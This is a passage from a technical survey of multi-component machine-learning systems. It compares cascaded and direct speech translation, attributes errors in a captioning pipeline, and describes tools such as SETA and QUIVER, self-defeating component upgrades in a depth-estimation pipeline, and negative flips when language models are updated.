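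The broadest recent comparison is *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 cascades, four direct speech models and six speech-capable language models on translation between English and either Chinese or one of several European languages. The cascades were the most reliable overall, but the best speech-capable language models equalled or beat them in several conditions.

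Their most informative test kept the language model family the same by comparing Qwen3-Omni, a speech-capable model based on Qwen3, with cascades in which Qwen3 translated transcripts from four recognisers. The scores below come from a version of xCOMET, a learned measure of translation quality on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test | Qwen3-Omni, direct | Whisper recogniser + Qwen3 | Best cascade with Qwen3 |
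|---|---|---|---|
| Read sentences (FLEURS), from English | 94.4 | 92.7 | 93.1 |
| Read sentences (FLEURS), into English | 93.5 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| Volunteer recordings (CoVoST2), from English | 87.7 | 84.1 | 88.3 |
| Volunteer recordings (CoVoST2), into English | 85.2 | 82.0 | 84.8 |
| European Parliament, from English | 91.8 | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| European Parliament, into English | 87.4 | 86.2 | 87.9 |
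| YouTube clips (WMT), from English | 66.3 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

Qwen3-Omni scored higher than the Whisper cascade in all seven rows, by 1.0 to 3.6 points. It beat the best cascade in five of the seven rows, but no difference reached 2 points, the size at which people agree with the measure about 90% of the time. An engineer who can choose the recogniser to suit the audio therefore loses little by keeping the recogniser and translator separate. The test does not completely isolate the effect of the boundary, because Qwen3-Omni needed extra training to connect speech to the language model.

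Papi and colleagues also asked native speakers to score translations of 60 volunteer recordings for each of eight language pairs. A cascade averaged 81.7 out of 100, the speech-capable model Voxtral 80.4, and the direct speech model Seamless 78.3. The order varied by language pair: the cascade scored 9 points higher than Voxtral from Italian to English, while Seamless came first from English to Spanish. The speakers marked 10 omissions and 9 cases of undertranslation in Voxtral's translations, compared with 6 and 4 in the cascade's. These counts are small, but Bentivogli and colleagues (2021) had already found more undertranslation in direct models.

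### Noise, accents and unfamiliar terms

Direct models have an advantage when there is background noise. Papi and colleagues added other people's voices or ambient sounds to clean recordings. With background voices, every system's score fell by at least 38%, but five of the six speech-capable language models held up at least as well as the cascades. The researchers found that recognisers in noise often produced words nobody had said. The language models that translated these transcripts had no audio to check them against, and repeated or amplified the errors.

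An engineer who compares recognisers only on clean speech can miss such a weakness. With Aya as the translator, cascades using the Whisper and Seamless recognisers both scored 93.2 on read English sentences. On the YouTube clips, which contain background noise, the Whisper cascade scored 66.2 and the Seamless cascade scored 36.6. Noise may not be the only reason for the gap, because the clips last 30 to 50 seconds and Seamless has no built-in support for long recordings.

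The results for accents are less consistent. For accented English, the cascade of Seamless and Aya scored 91.7, ahead of Qwen3-Omni's 88.5 and Voxtral's 87.8, so a well-chosen recogniser mattered more than removing the boundary. But Whisper cascades scored 39 to 43% lower on regional Chinese dialects than on standard Mandarin, while Voxtral, whose audio encoder also comes from Whisper, scored 18% lower. When Whisper translated the speech into English by itself, it scored only 5% lower. This suggests that much of the loss arises when the cascade transcribes the dialect, although a small drop can also mean that a system does poorly on both dialects and standard Mandarin.

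Neither design was clearly better at handling specialist vocabulary. Wrong terms made up 11.5% of the errors that the native speakers marked in the cascade's translations and 13.5% in Voxtral's. In a separate test on parliamentary speeches, accuracy on names and terms depended largely on which language model was used.

### Where each design has the advantage

Cascades remain a good choice for long recordings. Several scored about as well on whole talks as on separate sentences, while two of the speech-capable models lost more than 90% of their score. Voxtral, a speech-capable model that combines its representations of the whole recording before translating, avoided such a large loss. Cascades were also steadier than most direct systems on emotional speech, even though their translators had no access to tone of voice.

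Direct models have an advantage where good recognisers are hard to build. In *NaijaS2ST* (2026), which covers Nigerian languages in several accents, a fine-tuned direct model and Gemini 3.1 both translated better than a cascade. *Ti-Audio* (2026) reports that its own direct model beat cascades on Tibetan dialects. An ordinary transcript isn't possible for languages with no written form.

Direct models currently do better on spoken output too. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) tested translation from English into ten languages and estimated automatically how natural the speech sounded. The direct models Qwen3-Omni and Seamless scored 4.32 and 3.65, while two cascades with separate synthesisers scored 2.66 and 2.41. Scores for the text translations were closer, at 0.880 for the leading direct model and 0.861 and 0.852 for the cascades. One cascade used Voxtral to translate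 the speech directly into text, so its only boundary was between Voxtral and the synthesiser.

Removing the transcript doesn't guarantee a faster system. In Papi and colleagues' measurements, Qwen3-Omni and a cascade with Aya were both roughly 30 times slower than the small direct speech models.

A cascade's transcript also lets people correct errors before the translator runs. A clerk, for example, can change "duck" to "dock". A direct model may be able to produce a transcript on request, but that would be a second output from the same audio, so it could contain "dock" while the translation still had "Ente".

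## An image-captioning pipeline: finding which component is at fault

Errors in photo captions can be harder to trace than errors in speech translation, which an engineer can often trace to one misheard word. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues paid people to correct the output of one component of a captioning system at a time. They then ran each corrected output through the rest of the system and measured how much the captions improved.

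### The captioning system

Fang, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back*, describe the system, which they built at Microsoft Research. It has three trained components in a chain:

- The detector receives the photograph and gives a score to each of 1,000 common caption words, including verbs and adjectives. It passes on the words it has probably found, with their scores.
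- The language model receives only those words and scores, never the photograph, and writes 500 likely captions. It learned from over 400,000 human captions, together with the words the detector had found in the pictures.
- The ranker chooses one of the 500. It considers how probable each caption is according to the language model, how many detected words the caption mentions, and how well it matches the photograph.

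In Fang and colleagues' own test, human judges rated 34% of the system's captions as good as or better than captions written by people.

### Repairing one component at a time

Nushi and colleagues took 1,000 random photographs from MSCOCO, a public collection of captioned images, and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers repaired the detector by adding missing objects and activities to its word list and removing wrong ones. They repaired the language model by deleting captions that made no sense or were not fluent, without seeing the photograph. They repaired the ranker by looking at the photograph and picking the best of its top ten captions. For the language-model repair, they also checked only the top ten, because checking all 500 would have been too much work.

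Workers then rated the final captions from 1 to 5. A caption counted as satisfactory if most of its raters gave it a 4 or 5.

| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% | +11.3 |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% | −0.7 |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% | +10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | +1.5 |
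| Ranker | 73.6% | +15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | +29.1 |

The system's designers had expected repairs to the detector to help most, but repairs to the ranker helped more. This result depends partly on how the researchers designed the repairs. To simulate a repaired ranker, they had people choose captions for other people to judge, and an engineered ranker is unlikely to do as well. The language-model repair could only delete sentences, so a model that wrote better ones might have gained more than 1.5 points. Nushi and colleagues accept that perfect components are often unrealistic, and suggest applying only some of the corrections to simulate a more modest improvement.

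The ranker also depends on the candidates it receives. For 19.2% of the photographs, most workers found no suitable caption in the top ten, which limits the ranker repair to about 80.8%. The three repairs together reached 86.9%, so part of that gain required better candidates from the earlier components.

### The teddy bear with glasses

One photograph shows a teddy bear wearing glasses, with a keyboard. The detector listed teddy (0.92), computer (0.91), bear (0.90), wearing (0.87), keyboard (0.84) and glasses (0.63). The system captioned the photograph "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although it contains no computer.

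Workers removed "computer" from the list, and the other five words received a score of 1.0. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear. The word list was now correct, but the caption was worse. Nushi and colleagues call it a non-monotonic error when a component improves and the system's output deteriorates.

This probably happened because the later models had been fitted to the detector's usual output, in which scores vary and some words are wrong. The language model could easily leave out "glasses" when its score was 0.63, but the repair raised the scores of "glasses" and "teddy" to 1, removing the difference between them. The language model uses the logarithm of each word's score as one of its inputs. If that input had a weight of one, the repair would multiply the model's preference for "glasses" by 1/0.63, or 1.59, but its preference for "teddy" by only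 1/0.92, or 1.09.

The language model also favours sentences that use every word on the list. To fit "wearing" and "glasses" into a plausible sentence, it added a person, because in ordinary captions people wear glasses far more often than teddy bears do.

Fang and colleagues had not tuned the ranker for the corrected list either. They had set its weights using captions that the language model wrote from real detector output. The repair also changed the meaning of the scores, which now measured agreement among the workers instead of the detector's confidence.

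The same effect appears in the averages for all 1,000 photographs, but it is weaker. Repairing the detector raised the captions' accuracy rating from 3.67 to 4.04 out of 5 but lowered the language rating from 4.51 to 4.43. The captions also made slightly less sense. For example, when workers corrected the list of activities, the language model sometimes produced sentences such as "A woman holding an office".

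Nushi and colleagues did not retrain the later models on corrected lists, so their experiment can't confirm this explanation. A language model that learned from ordinary captions may also be poor at describing odd scenes, whatever scores it receives. In another photograph, the list included "horse" both before and after the repair, but none of the candidate captions described the unusual scene. Retraining doesn't always solve the problem either, as Wu and colleagues found when a better depth estimator made car detection worse.

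### Why an error may have no single cause

One way to assign blame is to ask whether repairing a single component would remove the error. More than one component can meet this test. For one photograph, the system wrote "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57. The language model had written an implausible sentence and placed it 108th out of 500. The ranker had then chosen that sentence despite the low score for "blender". Either removing the word or choosing a different caption might have prevented the error.

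The test can also be inconclusive. A photograph of a guitar got a poor caption because "guitar" was not among the 1,000 words. The workers' repairs could not help, since the interface between the detector and the language model could not carry the word.

The overall results can hide such cases. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from all the repairs together, but that doesn't show that each component caused its own share of the bad captions. Suppose there are 20 bad captions. Repairing either the detector or the ranker would fix the same ten, and the other ten need both repairs. The separate gains of ten and ten then add up exactly to the joint gain of 20, even though none of the 20 errors has a single cause.

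### Would specifications settle the question?

Kästner and colleagues use the captioning system to illustrate their argument that learned components lack the specifications an engineer would need to tell which one is at fault. Even human judges may disagree about whether a caption is correct.

The teddy-bear case supports this argument. Kästner and colleagues consider it acceptable for the language model to add an object that makes a sentence more plausible. If the designers had written a rule against mentioning anything not on the list, the added person would be the language model's fault. Without such a rule, an engineer could equally blame the new scores, which were unlike any in the language model's training data.

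But specifications wouldn't always identify a single faulty component. If one rule barred the detector from reporting absent objects and another barred the ranker from choosing captions with low-scoring words, both would be at fault for the blender. Investigators of the Tempe crash could read the rules Uber had written for its path predictor, and they still gave three causes for the wrong prediction.

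Learned components can also have a weaker, statistical specification. Fang and colleagues' detector passes on a word only if words with similar scores were correct often enough on held-out pictures. An engineer can check this requirement over thousands of photographs, but can't use it to decide whether one false "blender" is a fault, because it permits a certain share of false words. Kästner and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger for individual errors than for a component's overall performance.

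### SETA: comparing clean and disturbed runs

The full set of human repairs cost up to $1,850 for 1,000 photographs, and the approach works only where people can read and correct what passes between components. SETA, the method that Chowdhury and D'Souza applied to railway images, needs no human corrections. It uses execution traces, which record which components ran and what each one received and returned. The procedure has five steps:

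1. Run the system on a clean image and record the trace.
2. Disturb the image, for example with artificial fog, and run the system again.
3. Compare each component's two outputs using rules called metamorphic relations, which state how the outputs should be related. A classifier, for instance, should give the same label both times.
4. Count the run as a failure if any component breaks a rule.
5. For each component, calculate the share of failed runs in which it broke a rule, then scale these shares so that they add up to one.

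Suppose 100 runs fail, and the detector breaks a rule in 80 of them and the classifier breaks one in 40. Their shares are 0.8 and 0.4, which become 0.67 and 0.33 when scaled to sum to 1. In at least 20 runs, both broke a rule. The classifier may have failed in those runs only because the detector gave it a bad crop, but its score rises anyway. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that the scores measure correlation with failure and do not prove responsibility. They also note that people have to write the rules, which may be incomplete.

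The published rules for the railway detector seem to have a gap. Any object the detector finds in the foggy image must match one from the clean image, with the same label and nearly the same position. But no rule requires it to find all the original objects, so a detector that found nothing in fog would pass. The algorithm also adds a point to a component that ran on only one of the two images. If the detector finds a speed sign in the clean image but misses it in the foggy one, and the run fails for some other reason, the speed-sign classifier gets the point even though the detector missed the sign.

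Chowdhury and D'Souza tested SETA on three systems. In the railway system, only two of the five classifiers ever ran, so the other three received no meaningful score. The second system combined three image classifiers, and SETA estimated the accuracy of each on disturbed images:

| Classifier | SETA's estimate | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 84.94% | 83.09% |
| VGG16 | 81.74% | 79.84% |
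| Custom network | 81.33% | 80.00% |

Every estimate was within two points, but SETA picked the custom network as the weakest even though VGG16 was slightly worse. The third system read text in photographs. For the seven images in the published results, an average of 61% of the disturbed versions produced output within two character edits of the original.

None of these tests checked SETA's attributions against a component known to be at fault. The three image classifiers do not take input from one another, so testing SETA on them could not show whether it handles propagated errors correctly. A stronger test would introduce a fault into a chosen component, as researchers have done in a retrieval system, and check whether SETA identifies that component.

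### QUIVER: measuring how far a change spreads

*QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026) measures how much a change in one component's output alters the outputs downstream. The method was developed for systems made of several language-model calls. An engineer runs the same query several times and records every component's output. The outputs vary slightly even at settings meant to make a language model repeatable, and QUIVER uses this variation as a natural experiment.

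For each pair of runs, it calculates a distance between the two outputs of every component. Two labels have a distance of 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For sets of documents, the distance is the share of documents that appear in only one set. For text, it is the difference between two embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. The sensitivity of a downstream component B to an upstream component A is then

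sensitivity = average of (distance between B's outputs ÷ distance between A's outputs),

taken over the pairs in which A's outputs differed noticeably. Suppose two versions of a search query are 0.2 apart and each retrieves 20 documents, 15 of them the same. The two searches found 25 different documents in all, and ten appear in only one set, so the distance is 10/25 = 0.4 and the ratio is 2. An average above 1 means that B amplifies changes in A, and an average below 1 means that B absorbs them. If B has several inputs, a regression estimates the effect of each one.

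Nilayam and Nayak tested the method on two commercial chat assistants and a public question-answering system. In the first assistant, one component rewrites the user's query, another retrieves documents, a planner decides what to do next, and a composer writes the answer. The sensitivities along this chain were 1.128, 0.295 and 1.069. Their product predicts that a change in the rewritten query will shrink to 0.356 of its size by the time it reaches the answer, and direct measurement gave 0.366. The prediction for a second route through the same assistant also matched measurement to within about 4%, which is encouraging, although both checks come from one system.

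The average sensitivity of document retrieval to the rewritten query was 1.128, but the median was only 0.650. Most changes shrank at this step, while a minority grew because one different word in a query can bring in a different set of documents. In the second assistant, the component that reorders search results had an average sensitivity of 9.0 to one of the planners, but the component that wrote the answer had a sensitivity of only 0.34 to the reordered results. A large change in the middle of a system may therefore have little effect on the answer.

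A change can also send a query along a different route, for example by making the planner skip a search. In the first assistant, the route changed in 12.9% of the repeated pairs, compared with 37.5% when the researchers replaced the rewriter's prompt. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the new prompt, because the researchers tested it on 115 queries chosen for being close to a change of route.

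Changing one label from another early component produced almost the same rate of changed routes, 36.5%, but by a different mechanism. With the new rewriter prompt, the retrieved documents changed first, and then the planner's output changed by only about 0.01, but that change included a new category, which was enough to alter the route. With the changed label, the planner's output changed by about 0.27. A test that counted only changed routes would not have distinguished the two faults.

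The researchers saw the route stay the same whenever the rewritten query changed by less than about 0.25. They had few examples below 0.4, so changes below 0.25 might also alter the route. The sensitivities also depend on the distance measures used, and engineers need to re-estimate them after a major change to a prompt, model or search index. In the first assistant, several components read the same user query, which can make one component seem to affect another when both are responding to the query.

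Nilayam and Nayak also compared each component's real output with the reference output in the first assistant's test data. The average distance was 0.05 for a component that labels queries and 0.65 for the rewriter. Testing the retrieval component on the reference queries would therefore give it inputs quite unlike the ones it normally receives.

QUIVER measures change but not quality. A retrieval component should return different documents when the query really is different, so high sensitivity is not necessarily a fault. In the teddy-bear case, QUIVER could have measured how much the caption changed after the repair, but a person would still have had to judge that the new caption was worse.

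## A better depth estimator that made car detection worse

The captioning models weren't retrained when workers corrected the word lists they received, so it isn't very surprising that some captions got worse. Wu and colleagues tested whether retraining the downstream models would prevent this kind of failure, using a vision system of a kind that a self-driving car might use. They replaced one component with a version that scored better on its own test and retrained every component that depended on it, but the system still became worse at detecting cars and pedestrians.

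### The system and the update

The system starts with a stereo image, a pair of photographs from two cameras mounted side by side. The closer an object is, the more its position differs between the two photographs. This difference, in pixels, is called the disparity. A neural network called PSMNet estimates the disparity at every pixel, and a fixed formula converts the disparities into distances. The result is a cloud of 3D points, called pseudo-lidar because it has the same form as lidar data. One detector uses the photographs and the points to locate cars, and another uses them to locate pedestrians.

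Wu and colleagues trained two versions of PSMNet, the old estimator to minimise average error in depth and the new one to minimise average error in disparity. The test also measured disparity error, which favoured the new estimator, and the new estimator scored 1.21 compared with the old one's 1.28. The researchers then trained car and pedestrian detectors on each estimator's output, using two detector designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet.

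The images came from KITTI, a public collection of street scenes with stereo photographs, lidar measurements and labelled objects. The detectors' scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is highest when a detector finds every object without false alarms. A car detection counts only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least 70% of the space they cover together. For pedestrians the threshold is 50%, and the score covers only people within 20 metres.

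| Detector and view | Old estimator | New estimator | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN, 3D | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Point-RCNN, from above | 50.34 | 49.30 | 78.43 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet, 3D | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet, from above | 43.79 | 42.77 | 67.35 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN, 3D | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN, from above | 38.51 | 31.47 | 63.00 |
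| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet, 3D | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet, from above | 50.49 | 48.29 | 65.92 |

Seven of the eight scores fell, and the other, Frustum PointNet's 3D score for pedestrians, barely changed. Every score was far higher with the true disparities (last column), so better disparities can help these detectors a great deal. A small improvement in a component can therefore make a system worse even when a larger one would make it much better.

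An improvement is self-defeating if it makes even one retrained downstream model worse, so an update that helped the car detector but harmed the pedestrian detector would still qualify.

### Why disparity error is a misleading measure

Let Z be an object's depth in metres and d its disparity in pixels. Then

Z = C / d,

where C is the camera's focal length in pixels multiplied by the distance between the two cameras in metres. You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-LiDAR++*, give typical KITTI values of 721 pixels and 0.54 metres, so C is about 390. Differentiating shows that a small disparity error changes the depth by C/d² times that error. Since d = C/Z, this becomes

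depth error ≈ (Z² / C) × disparity error.

A one-pixel error therefore shifts an object by about 0.26 metres at a distance of 10 metres (100/390) and by about 4.1 metres at 40 metres (1,600/390). The disparity score counts the two errors equally, although the second is 16 times as large in metres.

The overlap rule makes this worse for distant cars. Suppose the detector predicts a box of exactly the right size for a car 4 metres long, directly ahead and facing away from the camera, but places it e metres too far away. The overlap is (4 − e)/(4 + e), which drops below 0.7 once e exceeds about 0.7 metres. A disparity error of 0.17 pixels causes a shift that large at 40 metres, compared with about 2.7 pixels at 10 metres. You et al. observed that the points from stereo systems often keep the shape of the car but place the whole car too near or too far, in one of their examples by about 2 metres.

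Wu and colleagues also measured the disparity error separately by distance.

| True distance | Old estimator | New estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 m | 1.32 | 1.21 |
| 20 to 40 m | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| Over 40 m | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| All distances | 1.28 | 1.21 |

(The paper's caption swaps the two estimators, but its text agrees with the numbers.) If every pixel counts equally, these averages imply that roughly four-fifths of the pixels were within 20 metres, so nearby pixels largely determined the overall score. By the formula above, the new estimator reduces the depth error by about 3 centimetres at 10 metres but increases it by about a third of a metre at 40 metres. Most cars in the data are relatively far away, which is probably why the car detectors got worse.

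Yurong You and colleagues had earlier made the opposite change on KITTI, training PSMNet to minimise depth error instead of disparity error. Point-RCNN's 3D score for cars of moderate difficulty rose from 44.9 to 46.8, and its bird's-eye-view score rose from 56.0 to 61.9. PSMNet also smooths neighbouring disparities in the same way across the whole range, although the difference between disparities of 85 and 86 is a few centimetres of depth, while the difference between 5 and 6 is more than 10 metres. Changing the network to smooth over depths instead raised the two scores further, to 50.1 and 64.0.

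### Upstream, approximation and estimation error

To explain how retraining can fail, Wu and colleagues split the downstream error into three parts. Consider an upstream model v and a downstream model that uses its output, and define four error levels:

- E_best is the lowest average error that any system could achieve on the downstream task.
- E_any is the lowest error that any downstream model could achieve with v's output.
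- E_type is the lowest error that a downstream model of the chosen type could achieve with v's output.
- E_trained is the error of the downstream model that the engineers actually trained.

The excess over the best possible error is then

E_trained − E_best = (E_any − E_best) + (E_type − E_any) + (E_trained − E_type).

The three brackets are the upstream error, the downstream approximation error and the downstream estimation error. If an update raises the total, at least one of them must have grown, even if the others shrank.

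Upstream error grows when the new output contains less of what the downstream task needs. This can happen when the two models are evaluated by different measures, as with disparity and car detection, or when they need to be accurate on different inputs. Wu and colleagues give the example of an image model that learns to separate cats from dogs. It could improve by representing all dogs in nearly the same way, but a downstream model that identifies dog breeds would then lose the details it needs.

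Approximation error grows when only a more flexible downstream model could use the new output to get a better result. Suppose the upstream model places each case at a point on a plane, and the downstream model separates two classes with a straight line. More accurate points may form a pattern that only a curve can separate, and retraining the downstream model would still produce a straight line.

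Estimation error grows when the chosen type of downstream model includes a good one, but the training method does not find it with the available data. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a downstream model that can fit curves but has only six training examples. More accurate points require a more complicated curve, and six examples are too few to determine it.

### The pedestrian detector and its training data

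The pedestrian result needs a different explanation from the car result. The pedestrian score covers only people within 20 metres, where the new estimator was more accurate, so the depth error probably fell. Yet Point-RCNN's 3D score dropped by almost 7 points.

Wu and colleagues suspected the training data, which included pedestrians at every distance. The new estimator probably made the point clouds of distant people noisier, and those examples could have made it harder for the detectors to learn what even a nearby person looks like. The researchers therefore removed pedestrians beyond 20 metres from the training data and retrained the detectors.

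| Detector | Pedestrians in training | Old estimator, 3D score | New estimator, 3D score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN | All distances | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Point-RCNN | Within 20 m | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Frustum PointNet | All distances | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Frustum PointNet | Within 20 m | 44.10 | 46.14 |

When the training data included only nearby pedestrians, both detectors performed better with the new estimator. The scores above also reversed. The new depth maps did contain more useful information about nearby people, but the original detectors had failed to use it. The experiment doesn't show whether approximation error or estimation error caused that failure. Engineers could investigate by training the same detector on more data and, separately, a more flexible detector on the same data.

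The reversal overstates the new estimator's benefit to Point-RCNN, because removing distant pedestrians from the training set helped Point-RCNN with the new estimator but hurt it with the old one. With the better training set for each estimator, Point-RCNN would score 34.42 with the old one and 34.20 with the new one, so the upgrade would not improve it. Frustum PointNet would improve from 44.10 to 46.14.

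### Two errors that cancel

A downstream model with two upstream models can also perform poorly because the best version of one upstream model depends on the other. In a hypothetical warehouse system that measures loads, model U estimates the height of a pallet, model V estimates the height of the box on top, and a downstream model W calculates the total. U and V both misjudge where the pallet ends and the box begins. When they place that boundary 1 centimetre too high, U overestimates the pallet's height by 1 centimetre and V underestimates the box's height by the same amount.

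| Heights in cm | Load 1 | Load 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True pallet and box | 10 and 20 | 10 and 18 |
| True total | 30 | 28 |
| Output of the old U and V | 11 and 19 | 9 and 19 |
| Total from the old U and V | 30 | 28 |
| Output of a perfect U and the same V | 10 and 19 | 10 and 19 |
| Best total W can now give | 29 | 29 |

With the old U, W only had to add the two numbers, and the errors cancelled. With a perfect U, W receives the same two numbers for both loads, so even after retraining it can't return 30 for one and 28 for the other. If the two loads are equally common, its best answer is still off by 1 centimetre on average.

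Wu and colleagues call the added error the upstream compatibility error. It is the difference between the lowest error W could achieve with the actual pair, U and V, and the lowest it could achieve if V were the ideal match for U. In the warehouse, this error rises from 0 to 1 centimetre because the old V was an ideal match for the old U, but the ideal match for a perfect U is a V that measures boxes correctly. The rest of the upstream error, which would remain even with an ideal match, is zero before and after the update.

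An upgrade can also cause harm by making U's outputs more like V's, a risk shared by systems that average several models. Wu and colleagues think such links are plausible in advertising systems, where one model predicts whether a person will click on an advertisement and another predicts whether the person will buy the product. A person must click before buying through the advertisement, so the two models' training targets are related and their errors may be too. Wu and colleagues did not test for cancelling errors in their KITTI experiments.

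### How far the KITTI results go

The experiment shows that a self-defeating improvement can happen in a realistic system, but not how often. It covers one dataset, one disparity network and one update. The car scores fell by only 0.9 to 1.2 points, and Wu and colleagues report no error bars or repeated training runs.

Training the same model twice can produce differences of about that size. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, repeatedly trained a simple credit-risk model on identical data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. Its accuracy varied by about 0.9 percentage points around an average of 70.5%. Credit scoring is a very different task, so this is only a rough guide, but it makes any single car result weak evidence. All four car scores fell, but they are not independent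 evidence because they come from the same two estimators and the same images.

The earlier results from You and colleagues make the car finding more credible, because depth training beat disparity training there too, and by a wider margin. Point-RCNN's 7-point drop on pedestrians is also harder to attribute to chance, but Frustum PointNet's 3D score did not change, which suggests that the effect depends heavily on the detector.

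A poor choice of measure could reasonably explain the car result. If the researchers had scored the estimators by depth error, the old one would probably have done better. A simple remedy would be to score each component in the units that matter downstream. But the choice of measure doesn't explain the pedestrian result, where the new estimator was more accurate at the relevant distances and the detector still got worse.

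### Keeping a component's output stable

Wu and colleagues suggest restricting what an upstream model can output, so that an update changes less for the models downstream. One option is calibration, which adjusts a model's scores to match its success rate. For example, 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 should be correct. Suppose an engineer set a downstream component to ignore detections that score below 0.8 when the old detector was overconfident. A new detector with more realistic scores would give many correct detections a score below 0.8, and the component would ignore them. If both versions are calibrated, a score of 0.8 means the same thing before and after the update.

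The researchers did not test this idea, and it would not have solved their problem. A disparity map contains no probabilities, and the car detectors got worse because the errors had moved to greater distances. Another option for this pipeline is to train the depth estimator and the detector together, as *End-to-End Pseudo-LiDAR for Image-Based 3D Object Detection* (2020) describes.

### Counting negative flips

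Software engineers call an update backward compatible if whatever worked with the old version still works with the new one. For a trained model, they can check this case by case by looking for negative flips, which are cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct answers that turn into errors.

Suppose an old model answers 800 of 1,000 test cases correctly and a new one answers 850, so accuracy rises by 5 percentage points. If the new model is right on only 760 of the original 800, there are 40 negative flips, or 5% of the cases the old model got right. Srivastava and colleagues recommend a second figure, the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made. Here that share is 110 of 150, or 73%. The other 27% are errors that downstream components have never had to handle.

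Negative flips occur even when nothing has been improved. In the credit-risk test, when two models were trained on the same data, one got wrong an average of 5.5% of the cases the other got right. Engineers should therefore compare the number of flips from an update with the number from retraining alone.

In a simulated update of a character recogniser, Srivastava and colleagues trained the old version on a small, clean dataset and the new one on five times as much data, but with the labels of "i" and "l", and of "o" and "0", swapped in a quarter of the relevant examples. Average accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, while accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%. The researchers then considered a fraud filter that searches receipts for fake company names such as "G00gle". They multiplied the accuracies of the individual characters and calculated that the chance of misreading this name would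 rise from 85% to 99%, but they did not run an actual filter.

Training can reduce negative flips. Srivastava and colleagues tested a method that penalizes the new model more heavily for errors on examples the old model got right. On a set of small photographs with some wrong labels, it improved both accuracy and compatibility, but accuracy on the mislabelled categories, cars and trucks, stayed below what clean data would have allowed.

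Other methods train the new model to imitate the old one, or set a maximum negative flip rate as a condition of training, as *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes. *RAGFlip* (2026) cites a method that mixes the old and new models' parameters. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with classifiers that gain new categories. Adding categories tends to shrink the margin by which the correct old category outscores the others, so a slight shift can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Protecting the old margins reduces negative flips, but the model may learn the new categories less well.

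None of these methods guarantees that the whole system will improve. In the warehouse example, perfecting U causes no negative flips in U, because the old U was wrong on both loads. The two negative flips occur in W's totals, so engineers have to count flips in the system's final output as well as in the component they changed.

### Updates to language models

Companies that build on a commercial language model often have to move to a new version, which they cannot retrain, because the provider withdraws the old one.

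In *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), Xu and Wu measured how success on individual questions changes when a customer changes only the model's name in a program. They ran 900 public test items in knowledge, mathematics and instruction following 50 times each on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted an item as reliably better or worse only if the change was statistically significant and its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points.

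Xu and Wu made nine comparisons, using three pairs of models and three kinds of test. In the six where the average score rose, results became reliably worse on 4.4% to 8.3% of the items. Ordinary workloads may show fewer changes, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were neither always right nor always wrong.

Part of the damage was to the format of the answers. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points under marking that ignores small differences in format. A person reading the answers might not notice a decline, but a program that expects an exact format could fail.

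The 50 repetitions mattered because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Across the nine comparisons, Xu and Wu found 202 reliable regressions. When they looked at a single randomly chosen answer from each model, they saw 175 negative flips, of which only 87 were reliable regressions. One run per item therefore missed more than half of the reliable regressions, and about half of the flips it found were not confirmed as reliable regressions.

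The risk also depends on what the prompt leaves out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) examined updates within the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families and found regressions in 22.9% of cases. Requirements missing from the prompt were almost twice as likely as stated ones to suffer a large drop. After one small GPT-4o update, the model was 48% less likely to produce answers that were easy to skim. A downstream component may depend on such unstated behavior. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) also found that, when language models judged search results, one prompt led to far more regressions than another across nearly all the model families.

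Choosing the best model for each step can also fail to improve the whole system. *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (2025) describes a chain of language-model steps that designs optical chips. The researchers gave each step to the model that had scored best on it. Only the step that extracts information from the user's request improved, and the full chain succeeded no more often. The step that selects components did worse than in any chain that used a single model throughout. In several trials, the selecting model could not fit the extracting model's output into the required template. Nobody retrained the models, so this is not a self-defeating improvement in the strict sense, but an engineer who had only the separate scores would have made the same mistake.

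Some failures come from the ordinary software around the model. *When the Model Retires* (2026) studied open-source programs that had to change language models, and found silent failures in 14 of 180 confirmed migrations. The programs caught the "model not found" error and instead returned an apology, an empty result or a default answer, such as "Golden Retriever" every time in an app for identifying dog breeds.

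The software company Tursio describes a more careful procedure in *Prompt Migration* (2025). Its engineers run a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeat until every task passes. They then run regression tests on the existing workload and add any failures as new test tasks. The company says this cut a migration from a couple of months to a couple of weeks.

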